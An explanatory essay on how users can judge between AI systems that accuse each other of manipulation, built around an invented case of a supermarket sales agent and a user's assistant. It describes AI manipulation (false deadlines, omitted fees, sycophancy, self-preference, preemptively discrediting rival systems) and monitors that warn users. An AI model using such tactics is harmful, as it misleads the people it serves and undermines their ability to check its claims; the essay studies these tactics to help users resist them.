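# How ordinary users judge between AI systems that accuse each other of manipulation

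## The user's problem when two AI systems accuse each other

Two AI systems can each tell a user, directly or by implication, that the other is manipulative or untrustworthy. The user cannot examine how either system works but still has to decide which one to believe and what to do. The systems may be assistants (general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok) or third-party agents, which another business runs for its own purposes, such as a shop's sales bot. Philosophers have studied much the same problem with human experts, and most of the evidence about it comes from related situations.

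In an invented case, Joan has £8,000 in an account that pays almost no interest. On her supermarket's website, a sales agent, an AI system that the supermarket runs, recommends a three-year savings plan at 5 per cent and adds that the offer closes at midnight. Joan pastes the conversation into her own assistant and asks about the plan. The assistant replies that the agent is manipulating her by setting a deadline to stop her comparing plans and by leaving out a charge for early withdrawals. Joan pastes this back into the supermarket's chat. At half past nine that evening, the agent answers that the assistant disparages other companies' products to protect the business of its provider, the company that trains and runs it.

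Both charges could be true, or both could be false and the plan could be an ordinary savings plan with a real deadline.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation here means covertly steering a person's beliefs, feelings or choices toward an aim that is hidden from them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation in nearly the same terms. Persuasion is broader and covers any attempt to change someone's mind, including with reasons the person can see and assess. If the agent tells Joan that 5 per cent beats what her bank pays, it is persuading her, and she can check the claim. It is manipulating her if it made up the deadline and pushes this plan over two better ones because the supermarket earns more on it.

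*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a definition under which manipulation misrepresents facts or plays on biases, while rational persuasion relies on sound argument. By that standard, a false deadline is manipulative even if the seller discloses its commission at the top of the page. The assistant and the agent could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about what counts as manipulation.

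A system can also mislead without intending to. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, reports a lawyer's account of GPT-4 inventing nine of the ten case citations in a motion. A system that accuses another can make honest errors like this too. Wachowiak and colleagues built a "warden", a second AI model that reads a conversation and privately warns the user, and had it watch people discuss investments with AI brokers, some of them honest. The warden sometimes treated the honest brokers' interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation.

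Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts, is harder to classify. If Joan's message already sounded suspicious, her assistant may have called the agent manipulative because she seemed to think so. Smith and colleagues point out that training on people's preferences can accidentally reward agreeable answers, and they discuss sycophancy as a form of AI manipulation. But a model that merely agrees isn't necessarily steering anyone toward a hidden aim, so it seems better to distinguish sycophancy from manipulation.

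The aim of advertising is plain, since everybody knows what a supermarket's sales agent is for. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) suggest that people see all chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys them. This describes Joan's assistant about as well as the sales agent. Advertising starts to become manipulation when the seller conceals part of the aim, such as a higher fee on one product.

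### Who accuses, and whether the user asked

Joan has heard an accusation from an assistant and a counter-accusation from a third-party agent. In other disputes, the accuser is a rival assistant that the user has consulted about a chatbot's answer. In 2025, for example, the Canadian Allan Brooks asked Gemini about a mathematical theory that ChatGPT had praised. The accuser can also be a monitoring tool. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a separate classifier that follows a user's conversation with a chatbot and alerts the user when it detects a manipulative pattern.

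It matters whether the user asked for the opinion. In the Tom's Guide article *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity what they really think*, a journalist asked each of the four for its honest, unfiltered opinion of the other three. The replies listed strengths and weaknesses, sometimes bluntly, but none accused a rival of manipulation. A user who asks "is this thing manipulating me?" suggests an answer, and a sycophantic model will tend to give it. An unprompted warning avoids that problem but depends on where the tool's makers set the threshold for warning, and a tool that warns readily will accuse some honest agents.

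### What one system can know about another

Joan's assistant can draw on its training text, web searches, and whatever she pastes in. The training text stops at some date and may not mention this particular agent. A search might find the plan's terms or complaints from other customers. The pasted conversation is probably the best evidence, but it shows only what the agent said. In the Tom's Guide exchange, Claude began with a similar caveat, saying that Anthropic makes it, that it had never used the rival products, and that it was inferring from public information.

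The assistant cannot see the agent's training, motives (if that is the right word) or instructions. Most providers and businesses steer their systems with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Neither the user nor another company's assistant normally sees it.

Such instructions can be drastic. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to persuade participants of a given answer, whether or not it was correct. They allowed it to lie, forbade it to change the answer under any circumstances, and asked it to build rapport and keep its messages short and casual. A participant would have read a few friendly lines from an "advisor". A second AI system reading the same lines might well have caught a false statement, but it could not have seen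 the instructions behind it.

The assistant can point to a deadline and a missing charge, but it is guessing when it explains why the agent behaved that way. The agent is guessing too, because it can't see the assistant's instructions and bases its own accusation on the general fact that companies like to keep their customers. That accusation has some basis. Some models do show self-preference, a tendency to rate themselves or their provider above rivals, and *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some of the 21 models it tested played down their own makers' controversies. But evidence about some models doesn't establish whether this assistant was biased tonight.

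### Goldman's novice and two experts

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He called this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use, so he cannot mark the experts' answers himself. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was really there and how good his eyesight is. For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do similar work:

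- the arguments the experts exchange
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who assess experts, including the credentials they grant
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman is cautious about how much a novice can learn from experts' arguments. He calls a statement esoteric when the novice is in no position to tell whether it is true, and exoteric when the novice can tell. Experts argue largely in esoteric statements, so the novice can seldom follow them all the way to a conclusion. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections standing, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that speed and smoothness are poor signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. They are nearly useless for judging between two AI systems, since both produce fluent text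 on demand. Joan has an advantage over Goldman's novice because much of her dispute is exoteric. She can read the plan's terms to see whether they include a charge for early withdrawal.

Agreement from others looks like strong evidence, and Goldman shows when it is worthless. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. The reasoning is Bayesian. Let H be the claim that the plan is a bad buy, X the assistant, and Y a second assistant that Joan consults. How far their joint verdict should move her depends on this ratio:

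P(X and Y say H | H) / P(X and Y say H | not H) = [P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, and H) / P(Y says H | X says H, and not H)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that X condemns 80 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. The first bracket is then 4, and if Joan started at even odds, she should now be 80 per cent confident that the plan is bad. If a second assistant is equally accurate and its errors are independent of X's, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises her confidence to about 94 per cent. But if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket is 1 and her confidence stays at 80 per cent. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

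This worry is more serious with AI systems than with human experts, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. In the Tom's Guide exchange, ChatGPT and Perplexity both said that Claude can be overcautious and wordy. They may both have been right, or both may have absorbed the same reviews. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. But he accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, so the practical warning to Joan holds even if he is right about the principle.

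Users can rely less on outside appraisals of AI systems than on those of people. Owens and colleagues observe that a lawyer's licence and professional duties back her advice, so the client need not judge it alone, but nothing comparable backs a chatbot's legal advice. Published test results and monitoring tools fill part of this gap, but they also give the user another system whose reliability she has to judge.

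Goldman considers it common sense that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's word counts for less. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap could have arisen without anyone lying. The two systems Joan is judging both belong to companies with something to sell, so she has to compare the companies' interests rather than just identify one.

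Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can judge the prediction, but on that day anyone there can, and a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Goldman concedes that a juror has no chance to collect the records of the expert witnesses in front of her. Joan's case is easier because she can put a dozen questions with known answers to both AI systems before midnight, which no court would let a juror do to a witness. But an agent may be accurate about interest rates in general and still slant its answers about the one plan it has instructions to sell.

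In practice, a user would take Goldman's five sources of evidence in a different order from his, with the easier steps first. She can consider what each company gains before looking anything up. Next, she can check facts that a layperson can verify, using a page that neither system controls, and then ask the systems test questions. Having the two systems answer each other, or bringing in a third system or a monitoring tool, makes more sense once she has some facts to check their answers against.

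Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the five kinds of evidence can help a novice who is truly at a loss. He argues that using each of them well takes expertise of its own. To discount a consensus, a novice has to know how much deference is normal in that field, and to weigh two conflicts of interest, the novice has to know which distorts more. If a mechanic's new brake pads work perfectly, that shows he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In long-running disputes, the dishonest side also takes care to look good on all five kinds of evidence. Levy thinks people actually use this evidence to extend trust they already have to new cases, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources will extend that misplaced trust.

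Levy seems right about hidden aims in Joan's dispute, because she can't see the agent's instructions however careful she is. His argument is much weaker against the withdrawal charge. Joan must trust that the published terms are the real ones, which Levy would count as extending trust, but most people have good grounds for that trust, and it doesn't depend on either chatbot. Levy's own remedy is for institutions to make the signals people already rely on reflect reliability more accurately, as trade associations once did for buyers who no longer knew their sellers. This advice is more for designers and regulators than for Joan.

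### How often people check

Judging by what people report, few seem to do even part of this. Owens and colleagues collected 153 Reddit posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026, by people who had used an AI system on a real legal matter of their own. In 15 posts (9.8 per cent), the user had compared answers from several models, and one user described making the models "argue with each other". About 30 users (19.6 per cent) asked Reddit users to comment on the AI's answer before acting on it. In 17.3 per cent of the posts, users described an independent check of any kind, whether with another model, an authoritative legal source or a professional.

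These are self-reports, and some authors may have checked without mentioning it, so the true rate of checking in this group could be higher. The figure for asking other people is too high for the wider public, who presumably turn to Reddit less than the authors in this sample, all of whom were Reddit users. Those who asked did not always get a legal opinion. Posts in forums about AI tools drew an average of 38.4 reactions, about 11 per cent of which discussed the substance, while posts in the legal forums drew an average of 2.5, about two thirds of which did.

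As far as the study reports, none of those users had two systems accusing each other, and no published experiment appears to have tested that situation with live assistants and a user who must choose between them. Wachowiak and colleagues came close. Their 120 participants talked to AI agents, including the broker, which secretly pushed a high-fee fund in some conversations. The warden sent some participants private warnings, but it never communicated with the broker, so the broker had no accusation to answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), AI systems did argue against each other, for 507 and 369 human judges respectively. But the debates were about scientific developments or the culprit in a detective story,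 not the debaters' own trustworthiness. Nobody seems to have measured how a countercharge like the supermarket agent's affects someone who has just read a warning.

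## What an accusation of manipulation shows by itself

Joan now has two accusations and has checked neither. "It is manipulating you" is hard to check as stated, because it is partly about an aim she cannot see. Before considering which accuser to believe, she can ask exactly what each system is accused of doing.

### Turning the charge into claims that Joan can check

The detector in *AI Watchdog* checks for five patterns: sycophancy, brand bias (favouring particular products), "sneaking" (adding or changing content beyond the user's request without making that clear), implying human feelings or experiences, and unsafe or misleading guidance. That list suits software that reads every message, but a person judging one savings plan is better served by accusations she can check against a document, the conversation itself or a second attempt.

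| The charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It told you something false | The offer is still open on the same terms the next day | The plan is gone the next day, as the agent said it would be |
| It left out something important | The terms contain a charge for early withdrawals that the agent never mentioned | The terms contain no such charge, or the agent mentioned it earlier in the conversation |
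| It is flattering you | It praises whichever plan you say you prefer | It tells you that your preferred plan is a poor choice and gives a reason |
| It has a hidden payment behind it | The seller's small print shows a higher commission on this plan, which the agent did not mention | The agent disclosed the commission, or the seller earns the same on every plan |
| It is keeping you from other sources | It tells you not to ask anyone else, or leaves you no time to | It names rival plans or independent advisers and gives you time to use them |

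The assistant makes two of these charges, that the deadline is false and that a fee was left out. Joan can check the fee tonight by reading the terms. The deadline is harder to check, because the clearest test is to see whether the offer is still available after midnight, and by then she may have lost a good plan. The agent counters that the assistant has a hidden interest, but even if it is right, that doesn't change whether the fee is in the terms.

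Some charges are much easier to confirm than to refute. One line of small print can prove a hidden commission, but finding no such line proves little, because companies do not publish all their arrangements. Flattery is hard to rule out for a different reason: a system that sticks to its view may only be following instructions, like the AI advisor in the first section that was forbidden to change its answer.

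Confirming a charge doesn't prove manipulation either. The agent may have left out the fee by mistake, and a persuasive tactic can accompany a true claim. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) classified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims. Appeals to scarcity, such as "closes at midnight", appeared in about 5 to 7 per cent. Honest advertisements use all three. The study also taught people and language models to recognise the strategies, and the full version of its briefing included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

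### What follows from two accusations

In a classic logic puzzle, everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. Suppose two AI systems, an assistant and an agent, are like that, and each calls the other a liar. If the assistant is truthful, the agent is a liar. If the assistant is a liar, its accusation is false and the agent is truthful. Exactly one of them is therefore a liar, but a user can't tell which from the exchange. The agent's accusation adds no information to the assistant's, because the agent would call the assistant a liar in either case. Asking either system a question with a known answer, such as whether two and two make four, would expose the liar.

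A manipulative AI system can say mostly true things, and an honest one can be wrong about a rival. When one system accuses another, both may be at fault, or neither. How likely each possibility is depends on how readily honest and manipulative systems make accusations.

Here is an example with invented figures. Each system has a 10 per cent chance of being manipulative, independently of the other. A manipulative system accuses any rival half the time. An honest system accuses a manipulative rival half the time and an honest rival 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the chance of each combination by the chance that both systems then accuse gives:

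| Assistant | Agent | Chance of this combination | Chance that each accuses the other | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.81 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.0020 |
| Honest | Manipulative | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Manipulative | Honest | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Manipulative | Manipulative | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |

The products add up to 0.0495. The agent is manipulative in the second and fourth rows, so the probability that it is manipulative, given that each system has accused the other, is (0.0225 + 0.0025) / 0.0495, or about 50 per cent. The probability for the assistant is the same. Joan should be far more worried about both systems than she was that morning, but she has no reason to prefer one to the other.

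Before the agent replied, the assistant's accusation would have raised the probability that the agent is manipulative from 10 to about 37 per cent. It would have raised the probability that the assistant is manipulative to the same level, because in this example manipulative systems make accusations much more often than honest ones. When the agent accuses back, both probabilities rise to 50 per cent, so the countercharge damages both equally.

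If honest systems accuse honest rivals 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, the product in the top row becomes 0.81 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0729, which is more than the other three rows combined, and the total becomes 0.1204. Each system then has about a 21 per cent probability of being manipulative. The most likely explanation, at about 61 per cent, is that two honest systems have misjudged each other.

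So a lot depends on how often honest systems raise false alarms, and there seems to be no published figure for assistants judging rival assistants. The rate may not be tiny. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden sometimes suspected honest brokers. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they asked language models to rate claims about events after the models' training, on a scale from 1 (least believable) to 7. They briefed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on common persuasion strategies without reminding it that persuasion is no proof of falsehood. On claims for which it reported no factual knowledge, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. The gap between the two, a measure of how well it told them apart, halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder added, the gap widened to 1.96. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder,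 but a system that knows a list of manipulative tactics and looks for them may well find them in an honest rival.

How Joan got the two accusations probably matters too. She pasted the assistant's accusation into the supermarket's chat, and an honest agent that has just read an attack on itself may be much more likely to call the attacker biased than one that hasn't. If so, the agent's counter-accusation is weaker evidence than the example assumes.

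The tie breaks as soon as Joan learns something about one system from outside the quarrel. If she had reason to put the initial chance of being manipulative at 20 per cent for the agent and 10 per cent for the assistant, then, with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, mutual accusation would leave them at about 70 and 35 per cent. Checking a single charge can separate them further. If both start at 10 per cent, and manipulative agents leave out such fees five times as often as honest ones, then finding the undisclosed fee in the terms raises the agent's figure from 50 to about 84 per cent and lowers the assistant's to about 23.

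### How people react to accusations

People do not treat accusations in this way, and the experiments point in two directions.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether short written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work were true. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI lie detector. The verdicts were right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent, barely better than chance, for others. Both the verdicts and the participants' answers used a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The analysis covered 373 people.

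When the detector flagged an account as a lie, participants placed their own answer an average of 19 points further towards "true". When it rated the account as true, they placed their answer only 5 points further towards "false". They departed further from the detector's verdict as the detector's confidence rose, especially when it flagged a lie. This made them less accurate. Given one true and one false account, the better detector alone would have ranked them correctly about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for the people who saw its verdicts.

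Part of the confidence effect may be arithmetic. Someone who ignores the detector and always answers near the middle of the scale will be further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. Likewise, someone who tends to believe everybody will be further from accusations than from acquittals. The effect of confidence also seemed to depend on both the detector's accuracy and the type of verdict, but this finding disappeared when the researchers put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. The finding that people did not simply accept a machine's confident accusation, even when the machine was usually right, looks solid.

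Loconte and colleagues explain the result partly by participants' overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, and partly by truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. According to this theory, people assume that others are honest until something gives them reason to doubt it, such as a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. This default serves them well because most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars account for much of the lying. It is less clear that the default suits AI agents, because a single dishonest instruction in a shop's system prompt reaches every customer. Accusing a stranger of lying is also socially awkward, though presumably less so when the accused is a sales bot.

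People may be more likely to accept an accusation if they asked for the verdict. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), described by Loconte and colleagues, some participants could choose whether to see a lie detector's predictions and others saw them regardless. Those who chose to see them followed the detector's accusations more often. Joan asked her assistant about the plan, so she is closer to the people who chose.

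Research on accusations between people suggests that accusing someone can benefit the accuser. The UC Santa Cruz press release *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001) reports four experiments by the psychologists Derek Rucker and Anthony Pratkanis on projection, their term for accusing someone else of one's own misdeed. In all four, participants cleared the accuser and blamed the target, even after the researchers had raised suspicions about the accuser's motives and even after evidence showed that the accuser was guilty. The tactic also worked on people who expected it to backfire. Pratkanis gives the example of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who called the publisher Henry Luce a liar while telling lies about him.

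This is the reverse of the Bayesian example, in which a lone accusation ought to cast as much suspicion on the accuser as on the accused. If the effect carries over to AI systems, a manipulative sales agent has good reason to call the assistant manipulative, and to do it early. But it is far from certain that the effect carries over, because the release does not give the size of the effects and describes one party accusing another, not two accusing each other. The result may differ from the lie-detector study's because people in the projection research already knew that somebody had done wrong and had to decide who, whereas the lie detector raised a suspicion that people might not otherwise have had.

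Pratkanis advises people to ask why someone is telling them something, what that person stands to gain, what the evidence is and what the other side would argue. If the answers are not definite, he suggests withholding judgement. Joan can safely do that only if the deadline is false or she can do without the plan.

### Warnings that come before the rival has spoken

An accusation can also come before any criticism. Suppose the agent had first told Joan, "Chatbots will tell you to avoid this plan. They say that about anything their makers don't sell." She would then have expected the assistant's criticism of the plan.

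In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2021) calls this tactic evidential preemption. A speaker asserts something and warns the hearer that she will meet contrary evidence, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it. The hearer then need not change her mind much when the evidence arrives. Begby argues that trusting someone's word on a subject normally includes trusting her grasp of the evidence on it. If Joan is right to believe the agent about the plan, she seems to be right to believe it about the plan's critics too. Begby thinks this allows a kind of exploitation he calls epistemic grooming, but he also defends preemption as a way of guiding people through evidence they cannot sort out alone. A bank uses preemption well when it tells customers that a fraudster may claim the bank's staff are corrupt.

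Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning by itself gives a hearer no reason to discount the critics. If you asked a passer-by for the time and she said that other people may tell you it is four o'clock but it is two, you would trust her less than if she had just said "two", because she has told you that people disagree. Butzer argues that a hearer should lower her confidence as soon as she gets the warning, by about as much as she would have if she had met the critics unprepared. When it does seem rational to discount the critics after a warning, as when a professor of constitutional law warns you about what you will hear in a bar, the reason is the professor's expertise, which would have been reason enough without the warning.

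Butzer also discusses an objection by Thomas Kelly, who imagines two equally expert witnesses, each ready to preempt the other. A coin toss decides which one you meet first, and it would be irrational to side with that witness just because you met them first. Begby accepts this but maintains that preemption can work when the hearer has good reason to trust one source and knows nothing about the other.

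If Joan has no more reason to trust one system than the other, the three philosophers' views all imply roughly that it makes no difference which chat window she opened first. They disagree about a user who has relied on one assistant for a year, mostly with good results, when it warns her about an agent she has never used. This situation is probably more common. Butzer would say that even she should treat the predicted disagreement as slight evidence against the assistant's claim. But his argument concerns warnings that merely acknowledge opposing views. He sets aside what Begby calls source discrediting, in which the speaker attacks the critics themselves, as most accusations of manipulation do. If the attack includes real evidence about the critic, the hearer learns something she wouldn't learn from a bare "others will disagree".

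When such attacks cover everyone outside a group, they can create what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an echo chamber. Its members hear other voices but have learned to distrust them, so more exposure does nothing or makes matters worse. Nguyen compares this with how cults teach members to distrust outsiders. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, which people often confuse with them. In a bubble, members don't hear other voices, perhaps by accident, and hearing them is usually enough to fix the problem.

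It makes matters worse through what he calls disagreement reinforcement. In his toy example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will deny that they exist. When outsiders deny it, the followers' belief doesn't change, and they trust the leader more for having predicted the denial. A real example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria. After a believer went in with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up, users of the online forum that had spread the theory decided he was a paid actor.

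The mechanism Nguyen describes needs only a trusted source and a prediction, so it can work between one user and one assistant. The two are not an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, because they are not a community. But if an assistant tells its user that rival systems have instructions to discredit it, every criticism from a rival looks like confirmation. If three rivals agree, the user can attribute that to shared instructions. Nguyen describes people inside echo chambers doing the same thing, treating independent critics as though they were all repeating a single source.

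### Inoculation, which looks the same

Psychologists use warnings with this same form to protect people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on AI literacy, traces the idea to William McGuire, who suggested in 1961 that exposure to weakened arguments would help people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a germ. The modern version, also called prebunking, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used five short videos about common manipulation techniques instead of rebutting particular claims. One field experiment ran such videos as YouTube ads, which reached about 5.4 million people.

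Both McGuire and Nguyen's cult leader could say, "Someone will try to mislead you, and this is how." The important difference is whether the warning helps people judge better or only makes them believe less. Suppose a person rejects 8 of 10 false stories and 2 of 10 true ones before training, and 9 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones afterward. She has mainly become more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person tells true from false and how readily she calls anything false.

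Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling reliable from unreliable news or just more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell the two apart without making them more suspicious in general. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people readier to call things false but no better at telling the difference. Paying people for correct answers did improve their judgement.

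Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says one reason for caution about the favourable result is that it uses only the research group's own experiments. If those share a flaw, such as fake stories that are too obviously fake, adding more of them does not correct it. He still thinks the result should move people somewhat towards believing that inoculation works. By contrast, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* analysed separate data on an inoculation game in which players act as producers of misinformation. It found that playing the game made people more cautious but little or no better at telling true from false. Any benefit seems likely to be modest and to depend on the materials.

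The human half of the study by Guo and colleagues fits this. They gave 749 American adults one of four briefings, or none for the control group, and asked them to rate true claims and AI-written false ones. The full briefing, with the reminder, did not significantly widen the average gap between the ratings of true and false claims. It did widen the gap for claims about unfamiliar topics, by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, although the margin of error ran from almost zero to 0.80. Belief in true claims did not change.

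All of this concerns headlines and written claims, but Joan is in a conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning in conversations with AI systems instructed to change people's political views. Before the conversation, some of the 3,208 participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent without significantly lowering their trust in AI overall. A more detailed warning that also disclosed which way the AI would argue worked no better.

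That is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect users, but a little worrying for Joan. Every AI in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results cannot show whether the warning would also have halved an honest adviser's influence. If it would, a sales agent could weaken an honest assistant's influence with three vague sentences. However, the warning came from researchers with nothing to sell, and a competitor's warning may have less effect. Advance warnings also do not always work. In *AI Watchdog*, briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed steered recommendations.

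### Telling a protective warning from a manipulative one

Since the two kinds of warning look alike and may have similar effects, a user has to look at what the warning contains. Three questions help:

- Does it name a specific tactic that the user can look for?
- Does it encourage her to check with someone else?
- Could anything she might find count against it?

"The agent will hurry you and won't mention the withdrawal fee; read section 4 of the terms" does well on all three questions, while "Don't listen to that chatbot, it's biased against us" does badly on all of them. Most real warnings probably fall in between, and some of the difficult ones show how much the questions can help her.

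Suppose the assistant tells Joan that the agent is hiding a fee and will deny it. A guilty agent would probably deny the charge, but so would an innocent one. If 95 per cent of guilty agents and 99 per cent of innocent ones deny such a charge, a denial is evidence of innocence, but too slight to matter in practice. Joan can follow the assistant's advice to ignore a bare denial, as long as she doesn't make the mistake of Nguyen's cult followers and trust the assistant more for having predicted it.

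Joan should not apply the assistant's warning about the agent's denial to any evidence the agent offers. The agent might answer that the supermarket waives the fee for loyalty-card holders, and point to the relevant clause. That answer is more than a denial, and the assistant's prediction gives Joan no reason to skip the clause. If the assistant had added that any document the agent produced would be fake, no evidence could count against the accusation, and Joan should trust the accusation less for that reason.

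A warning can fail the questions and still be true. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been right to think that most people around him were untrustworthy and out to undermine his beliefs. From the inside, that looks much like the outlook of an echo chamber. He could have told a friend about particular lies and perhaps shown him a foreign newspaper, but he could not have sent him to the neighbours for a second opinion. Orchinik and Rand's general warning that someone *can* prompt a language model to manipulate does not do especially well on the questions either. It is not about the conversation to come, and no single conversation could refute it. But it is true, and unlike most attacks by a rival, it applies to every language model, including any that repeats it.

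The hardest case for the three questions is a manipulative system that passes them. Suppose the agent tells Joan that her assistant's provider earns a fee when users open accounts with a competing bank, links to the bank's own announcement and urges her to check. If she checks and finds that it is true, she should read the assistant's remarks about savings plans with more care. But the agent may have chosen that true fact to draw her attention away from the withdrawal charge, and she still has to read the terms to find out whether there is one.

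## Weighing the accuser's interests and credibility

Before she opens the plan's terms, Joan can ask who runs each system and what that company gains if she believes its system. She is judging what psychologists call source credibility. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the usual definition, that a credible source is both expert (in a position to know the truth) and trustworthy (willing to tell it). The supermarket's agent may well be the more expert of the two about this plan, since the supermarket can give it the full terms, but Joan doubts whether it will tell her what is in them.

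### Who said it, and how long that matters

In the best-known early experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. They varied the source named at the end of each article, attributing the same submarine article to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Five days earlier, about 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, compared with about 1 per cent for *Pravda*.

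When an article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0 per cent of opinions moved towards its conclusion (the share that moved towards it minus the share that moved away). With a distrusted name, the figure was 6.6 per cent. The name made no clear difference to how much the students learned, as they got 84 per cent of the factual questions right in one case and 81.5 per cent in the other. Its effect on opinion was far larger on some topics than on others. The trusted name had a 36-point advantage on submarines, but on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist changed opinions slightly more than *Fortune* magazine did.

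Four weeks later, the net change had fallen to about 12 per cent for the trusted sources and risen to 14 per cent for the distrusted ones. This rise is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer thought of the source when giving their opinion.

These figures come from only 61 students, and the study had no unsigned article for comparison, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s name hurt. It also doesn't separate the two parts of credibility, because the students presumably thought Oppenheimer both better informed and more honest. Still, the fading matters in practice. Tonight Joan may dismiss the agent's remark about her assistant because it came from a sales bot. A month later she may have a vague idea that assistants run down other companies' products but not remember where she got it.

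A distrusted speaker can gain credibility by arguing against his own interest. In an experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly. Listeners tend to trust people who have nothing to gain from what they say, and stronger law enforcement seemed likely to hurt him. By the same reasoning, if the supermarket's agent told Joan that another bank pays more, she should take that more seriously than its praise for its own plan. But salespeople know this too, and a small concession can make a large false claim easier to believe.

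Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004). More credible sources were generally more persuasive, but high credibility was a liability under some conditions, which involved the message and the audience as well as the source. All of this research measures what persuades people, which is a good guide to the truth only if people trust the right sources.

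An accusation is often also a correction, as when the assistant tells Joan that something she has just heard is misleading. Guillory and Geraci (2013) and Ecker and Antonio (2021) found that the source's trustworthiness mattered more than its expertise in making corrections of a false claim effective. (Even after people accept a correction, the false claim may still influence their reasoning.) If this finding carries over to AI systems, the agent's countercharge targets the quality that matters more, because it questions the assistant's motive for criticising this savings plan rather than its knowledge of savings plans.

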